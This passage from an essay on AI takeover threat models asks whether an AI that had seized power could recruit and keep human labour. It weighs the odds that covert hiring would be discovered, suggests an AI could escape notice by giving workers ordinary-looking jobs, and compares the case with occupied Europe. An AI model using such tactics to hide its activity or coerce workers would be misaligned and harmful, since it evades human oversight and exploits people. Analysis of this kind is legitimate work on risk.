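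where n is the number of people hired. That is 90% for 100 people, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000. An AI that needed thousands of people for strange errands would probably be discovered. It could employ far more if the jobs were ordinary, because a man who installs transformers for a data centre has nothing to report.

Nobody has tested whether people would knowingly cooperate with an AI that had openly taken power. The experiments may understate cooperation, because participants could stop whenever they liked and lose nothing, whereas an AI ruler could take away their food or threaten their children. They may also overstate it, because participants had no reason to hate the robot that asked them to rename files. Even if an AI persuaded 10,000 people to do a small job each, this would be poor evidence that it could keep tens of millions of miners, drivers and electricians at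 work for years, since people doing a single small job have little time to organise, go slow or break the equipment.

Occupied Europe remains the better guide to that situation. Clerks and machinists there mostly stayed at work, but they had reasons that an AI might struggle to supply. Dutch officials had instructions from their own government, and French workers received francs that French shops accepted. An AI could offer a pump repairman any sum, but he would want the money only if he expected to be able to buy bread with it next month. To hire people openly after seizing power, an AI would also have to keep the banks and shops working, or feed its workers itself.
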